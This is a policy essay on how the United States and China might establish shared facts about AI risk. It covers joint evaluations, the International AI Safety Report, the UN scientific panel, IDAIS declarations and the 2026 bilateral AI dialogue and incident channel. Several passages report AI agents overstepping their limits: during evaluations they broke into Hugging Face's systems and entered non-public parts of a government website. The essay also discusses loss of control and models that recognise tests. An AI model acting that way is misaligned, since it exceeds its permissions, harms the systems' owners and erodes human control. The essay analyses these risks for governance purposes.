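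Replication by each side would be more convincing. CAISI reproduced Chinese developers' scores on public science and mathematics tests, so the two sides already agree on those scores. To let China replicate tests of closed models, American companies would have to give a Chinese laboratory the same access that CAISI gets. The companies would fear distillation, and their government would fear that the laboratory would learn to use the model for attacks. A company would reveal less if it ran a fixed set of questions itself while the laboratory's staff watched, but the staff would then have to trust that it was running the model it said it was.

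Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that joint evaluations of abilities related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons could leak sensitive information. They think shared protocols and research on verification are better suited to cooperation. On this view, the two countries might first agree on how to run a test, including the prompts, tools and computing budget, and then each test its own models. That would settle much of the argument about DeepSeek V4, but it would not show whether either government was honest about models it kept secret. Software that lets an outsider test a model without seeing it, and without showing its owner the questions, could help later. NIST records a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops such tools.

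Only allies have run joint tests so far. Britain's participation probably makes the K3 results more credible in Europe than in Beijing. But the British institute does not just repeat Washington's conclusions. In July 2026, *Import AI 465* (Clark 2026) reported the institute's finding that open-weight models had narrowed the gap with closed ones in hacking during the year. Two months earlier, CAISI had described a widening gap overall. The two bodies measured different things, so both may be right.

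A tester from a country outside both camps would have the same problem as Kydd's neutral mediator. If it badly wanted an agreement, each side might expect it to overlook a violation. It would also need access to closed models from both countries, which neither is obliged to give. A Chinese and an American laboratory running the same agreed test on the same models might be more persuasive than a neutral tester or either laboratory alone. If their scores matched, each government would have the result from a source it trusted and would know that the other did too.

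## International scientific reports on AI

Scientists from the United States and China have reviewed the existing research on AI and put their names to a common account of what it shows. This is easier than running the same agreed test together, which American and Chinese laboratories have not yet done. The scientists have worked through two official bodies, the International AI Safety Report and a United Nations panel, and at private meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. These groups deal mainly with the first of the three facts that rival states may need to share, the existence of a danger.

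### A report that began at Bletchley Park

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States and China took part. According to the UK government (2023), the participants agreed to support an independent report on the science. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

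Governments comment on the text but do not approve it. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair chooses the writers and has the final say on the wording. Each country at the summit could nominate one expert to an advisory panel, which reads the drafts. Panel members who still disagree with a near-final draft can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The writers summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

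Some nominees are much closer to their governments than others. In July 2025, the list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* named a deputy general counsel of the Commerce Department as the US nominee and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as China's. It also said members would promote the findings in their own countries.

The United States had dropped out by the second edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list China, but not the United States, among the countries with a nominee. Bengio said the US government had commented on drafts and then declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether it objected to the content or was withdrawing from international bodies generally, as it did from the World Health Organization that January.

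Britain still has a large role. Its AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec, and the British Crown owns the copyright. About two-thirds of the 33 writers work for American or British institutions, and only Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI works for a Chinese one. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, are senior advisers. The 18 companies that reviewed the text include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but no Chinese developer.

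### Where the half-hour figure comes from

A main finding of the 2026 edition is that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The figure almost certainly comes from METR's comparisons of AI models with skilled people. METR's best-known time horizons had already reached about an hour in March 2025. The report's figure is probably shorter because "reliably" here means succeeding much more than half the time.

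The finding therefore relies on measurements by an American organisation that mostly tests American models, using some tasks that a Chinese laboratory can't inspect. The nominees of about 30 governments and international organisations could comment on how the report used the figure, but they had no measurement of their own to compare it with.

The first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) uses much of the same evidence. It cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months, and its references include METR's page on time horizons. Its chart of scores on three benchmarks uses data from Epoch AI and includes FrontierMath, the set of mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for. The best FrontierMath score rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026.

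If a Chinese official doubts METR, a second international report that relies on METR should not convince them much more than the first. The same problem arose with published warhead estimates, where SIPRI and the Nuclear Notebook agree because the same researchers count the warheads for both. The two AI reports also share people. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report.

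### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, in a resolution that also set up a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. They summarise research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual report, without recommending policies. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended all 40, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. No country has more than two members. The Americans are Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and the Chinese members are Haitao Song and Jian Wang.

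The United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointments to the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian expert's links to state institutions.

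According to the UN's summary of the meeting, the American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and urged the UN not to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. China's representative asked the panel to make capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) a core issue and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The panel had not yet published any scientific findings to dispute, so the two governments were arguing about who should have a say over AI.

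| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the writers** | The chair | The Secretary-General recommends, the General Assembly appoints |
| **Do governments approve the text?** | No | No |
| **China** | Has a nominee on the advisory panel | Voted for the panel; two Chinese members |
| **United States** | Had a nominee in 2025; not listed in 2026 | Voted against the panel; two American members |

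The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The report mainly warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI can do. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow their instructions, and growing evidence that some already violate them. It put the American share of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters at 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent. This may be the closest thing yet to a joint estimate of the two countries' compute, since scientists from both belong to the panel. But according to a disclaimer, members agree only broadly with the text and are not expected to endorse every point.

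The panel presented the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, most groups ranked safety first, and only governments put capacity-building first, the priority China had urged in February. The panel's main warning was therefore not most governments' main concern. The United States took part at working level, and a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty.

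The panel's first short brief followed on 21 September and concerned an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. The panel found that stopping this incident was no assurance that humans could keep control of more capable agents, though it did not predict a serious loss of control.

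Four days later, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties could make a Chinese reader suspect that the panel would be lenient toward American companies. The September brief is some evidence against such leniency, because it was highly critical of how OpenAI's agents had behaved.

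### Statements signed by Chinese and Western scientists

Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023. The group has met five times, most recently in London in April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Participants sign as individuals, so they can agree on policies that the two official reports avoid.

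- **Oxford, 2023:** The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records a call for governments to monitor large data centres, require independent audits of frontier developers and set red lines. Anyone running a system that crossed one would have to shut it down, along with every copy.
- **Beijing, 2024:** IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* lists some of these lines. For example, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
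- **Venice, 2024:** In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, the scientists asked developers to demonstrate to their own governments that their systems would not cross the red lines. An international body could later verify that each country was enforcing this.
- **Shanghai, 2025:** The signatories called for red lines and for research into systems that are safe by design, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.
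- **London, 2026:** The scientists asked states to recognise a common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and named the United States and China as having a particular responsibility to coordinate.

The London statement also predicts that within a year, people outside government with minimal capacity will gain some state-level abilities to carry out cyberattacks, a prediction that anyone can check.

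Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the London statement in English and in an official Chinese translation, and the two do not quite match. The call for states to "commit to prevention efforts" becomes, in Chinese, a call for them to commit to working together on prevention. The stakes are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English version, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. These are probably translation slips, and they don't affect the main warning. Treaty negotiators would have to remove such differences, because both governments would later rely on the wording.

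The scientists have some access to the Chinese government. They presented their red lines to senior officials in Beijing in 2024, and the officials expressed enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that Yao and Yi Zeng also help lead China's AI safety institute. These ties let Chinese leaders hear the warnings from people they trust, but don't show the US government whether those leaders accept them.

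### What a government reveals by taking part

At the launch of the UN panel's preliminary report, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN, 2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the findings at length in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), including Bengio's warning that science could not rule out catastrophic harm. American officials can read that article, and Chinese officials know they can. It is therefore common knowledge, or close to it, that the panel issued the warning, but not that either government believes it.

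A government's participation in such a body is only weak evidence that it accepts the body's findings, because governments give up little by joining. Suppose Washington thinks Beijing is equally likely to accept or doubt a finding. A government that accepts it would send a nominee 95 percent of the time. A government that doubts it might still do so 75 percent of the time, to influence the text and learn what others think. Seeing a Chinese nominee should then raise Washington's estimate of the chance that Beijing accepts the finding from 50 percent to only 56 percent.

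If governments had to approve the wording, their approval would be more informative. For example, if a doubtful government would approve the finding only 20 percent of the time, its approval would raise the estimate to 83 percent. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a similar process for AI, in which an advisory council could revise the text and approve it by a two-thirds majority. The UN instead left the content to the scientists.

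Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he argues that governments need assessments that take political realities into account, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Government approval could have made the findings easier to cite in negotiations, but governments might also have removed the most useful ones.

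Non-participation is also hard to interpret. The United States objected to the UN's authority, which does not show that it rejects the science. A Chinese official can't tell from either body what the American government thinks of the danger.

Two parties can use the same term but mean different things. The UN panel's September brief uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping made his first known reference to the risk of losing control of AI. But according to DigiChina's *Forum*, an essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal suggests that the leadership may have a wider concern in mind, one that includes preserving human judgement and power. Americans could therefore be wrong to read Xi's remark as agreement with the panel.

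### Can joint authorship commit anyone?

The best evidence that joint work matters is its effect inside China. The Carnegie Endowment found that including prominent Chinese experts in international forums, such as the Bletchley summit, helped establish AI safety as a legitimate policy priority there. The reports also give officials a vocabulary. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed organising the planned government talks around the Safety Report's three kinds of risk: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. The Chinese version of the article, published by Tsinghua CISS, adds that the main obstacles to cooperation are more political than technical.

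This influence is much weaker than a commitment. The Soviet Union could not easily disown the missile figures it declared in 1979, because its own government had signed them. Both AI reports carry disclaimers saying that they do not represent the views of any government, so China could reject a finding without contradicting itself. The reports do not bind any state, including the absent United States.

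Critics can also point out that such reports arrive late. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the latest pace METR has reported, they grow about tenfold between one annual edition and the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) issued two updates in late 2025 to reduce this delay, the second in November. The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident shows that a large international group can respond within months. But neither the report nor the panel would have been fast enough to tell a government that a rival had just crossed a limit.

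Consensus can also make findings vague. The UN panel's range for the doubling time of task lengths includes both four months, which means eightfold growth in a year, and seven months, which means about threefold growth. This range is precise enough to establish that AI is improving quickly, but not to set a limit.

A government's own rules may be better evidence of what it believes, because they burden its own companies. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article, notes that a Chinese framework gives special attention to models trained with roughly 10²⁶ operations, and that a draft American bill aims for a similar threshold. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. These measures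 did not require a joint report, although scientists' shared warnings may have helped draw both governments' attention to the same dangers.

The scientific bodies could do more if they produced their own evidence. In the Group of Scientific Experts, seismologists from rival governments designed a monitoring system and tested it together, so each side knew how the other's data were produced. The AI panels depend on tests run by others, usually in the United States or Britain. Chinese members can question those tests in a meeting, but they can't offer Beijing results they helped produce.

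## The US–China talks on AI in 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other directly of serious incidents. Both have publicly acknowledged that AI carries risks, but they have not agreed on any facts about either country's chips or models.

### From Geneva to New York

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of the technology, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions, and no second round followed. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported the agreement.

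Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, by Tsinghua University's CISS, reports that Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Concern had grown in both countries since April, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. But *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) notes that the two governments had announced few details of the dialogue by July.

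The AI discussion began in New York on 20 September, when China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, met the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, for trade talks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) mentions the discussion in one closing sentence. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

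Discussing AI safety in the trade talks has advantages, since He Lifeng and Scott Bessent are senior and their teams meet often. But it also puts AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs, so a trade dispute could interrupt talks on both.

### One agreement, two names

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published lists of results. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and lists it seventh of eight items.

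Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", a term researchers reserve for superhuman systems. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese list does not mention this, and Xi was still calling it AI in November. The difference does little harm while the two sides are only exchanging views. In a treaty, a limit on "super intelligence" could apply to almost every model or to none, depending on which meaning applied.

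### What happened in November

The next exchange was due in November. In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. He said one aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had still not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether a separate round took place, and there is no public record of results from one.

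Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC they had agreed that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

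Neither point appears in the account by China's state news agency, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). In that account, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and always keep AI under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

| Subject | American statements | Chinese statements |
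|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed | Agreed |
| A channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| The term "super intelligence" | Agreed, according to the White House | Not mentioned |
| Comparing tests of models before release | Bessent expected it | Not mentioned |
| Minimum guardrails | Agreed, according to Trump | Not mentioned |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |
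| Keeping AI under human control | Bessent expected to discuss it | Xi called for it |

Only the first two rows are agreements that both governments have published. In them, both governments in effect acknowledge that AI carries risks and that an incident could be serious enough for one to contact the other. Each knows that the other has said so in public, so this acknowledgement is close to common knowledge. Neither list of results describes a particular danger or gives a figure for either country's computing power.

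In the last row, the two sides come close to a shared position, since each has endorsed human control in its own words. The military promise is harder to rely on than the one from Lima, which both governments reported. Bessent's wording also varied. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target might break the first rule but not the second. If China only leaves his version undisputed, it commits itself to little, as Soviet negotiators did when they heard the missile figures and did not dispute them.

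### How each side describes the danger

Xi has spoken mainly about misuse and human control, though "control" may mean something broader to China's leaders than it does to American researchers. In the autumn, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to address the risk that AI could escape control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Because these export controls would burden China's own companies, they are better evidence of concern than a speech. But they would also keep Chinese technology from rivals, which Beijing might want anyway.

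American officials put more weight on staying ahead. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). After Shenzhen, he described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. On the day he endorsed minimum guardrails, he said he would not allow strong regulation aimed at controlling and suppressing the technology.

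Fear of falling behind makes restraint harder even for a government that believes AI is dangerous. If restraining alone were worth −8 in the worked example instead of −3, a state would need to be 90 percent confident, rather than 80 percent, that the other would also restrain itself. If Washington valued a lead more than mutual restraint, no level of confidence would be enough. The public statements do not show which of these describes the American position, and Chinese officials are presumably unsure too.

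### What an incident channel can do

OpenAI has said that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of a website for Australian health statistics. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry's website, Beijing would see an intrusion from an American company's servers and would have to decide whether it was an attack.

If an American official called to explain, the report would become common knowledge between the two governments. A live conversation avoids the problem with confirmations in the electronic mail game because each side can hear that the other is listening. But Chinese officials would still have to judge whether the report was true.

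The value of an alert depends on how likely Beijing thinks one is after an accident and after an attack. Suppose it thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. It expects Washington to report only 60 percent of accidents promptly, because companies will miss some, and to falsely report 10 percent of attacks as accidents. By Bayes' rule, an alert raises the probability of an accident from 50 to 86 percent, and silence lowers it to 31 percent. If no channel existed, Beijing would have no reason to expect a call, so silence would leave its estimate at 50 percent. A channel can therefore make an unreported accident look more like an attack.

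Clear rules would reduce this problem. If both sides knew that Washington did not have to report small intrusions, Beijing could infer little from its silence about one. But the governments have not said what counts as an incident, who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes cites a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article in which Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria, either side could misread a technical event as an attack. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for building a habit of talking before an emergency.

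Even a well-run channel would reveal little about capabilities. An honest report that a model had broken out of a test would show that one model could do so, but not what the country's other models could do. A year without alerts might mean that nothing had happened, that nobody had noticed or that somebody had kept quiet. A government would also hesitate to report an incident if doing so exposed the abilities of a secret model.

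The channel also could not confirm that a government had dealt with the problem. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a state might be unable to prove that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive.

### What the talks are for

Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argues that the talks serve national security because they show Americans where China is going with AI. She also mentions learning about China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. This argument may win over sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials good reason to say less.

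Asia Times (2026) reported in July that some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and expected more American controls whatever happened. The United States did tighten China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, was more positive, describing the working-level and military contacts agreed in September as an effort to make relations more durable than the two leaders' personal diplomacy in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

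*Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (China Daily, 2026) reports that several American specialists at a Brookings event in October suggested starting small. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the two sides would first share limited information about incidents, including material already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment preferred technical exchanges on, for example, how to test models that recognise tests and how to build test environments they cannot escape. Both countries could benefit from such work without promising to restrain themselves, but a detailed account of how a laboratory contains its models might also help someone trying to break in.

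James Andrew Lewis, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, has negotiated with China and does not think arms control is a suitable framework yet. He said the two countries see the risks differently and that negotiators lack the necessary data. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue but says it must not drift towards global governance.

### Public data and official exchange

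There is no evidence that either government has used a public AI dataset in the talks, such as Epoch AI's counts of computing power or the American tests of Chinese models. But they have published so little about what their negotiators said that it can't be ruled out. Commentary on the talks does cite public data. China Daily's report on the Brookings event also quoted a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind American ones on benchmarks, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Chan's suggestion would give such data a modest official use.

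A more ambitious proposal is for the two governments to exchange the locations of their data centres and regular updates on the capabilities of their internal models. The locations would be easier to share, because satellites can already find the largest sites and a list of those would reveal little. An official list would also make later discoveries more informative. If China declared 40 large sites and a satellite found a 41st, Beijing would have to explain the omission. At present, an undeclared site is not evidence of bad faith, because neither country has promised to declare any.

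The remaining sites are harder to verify. Barnett warns that governments may refuse to include chips in military data centres. Even a state that had declared everything honestly would still have to convince its rival that nothing was missing. Small sites also matter more as training becomes more efficient. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency mentioned earlier is at the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, which run up to 60-fold. At the top rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,700 in a year, and satellites could easily miss a site that small.

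Updates on internal models would address a larger gap in public knowledge, but they would go out of date quickly. At METR's latest pace, time horizons would roughly triple between six-monthly updates. The rival also could not check an update without access to the model. And without an agreed limit, even honest updates would mainly show who was ahead, which carries risks in a close race.
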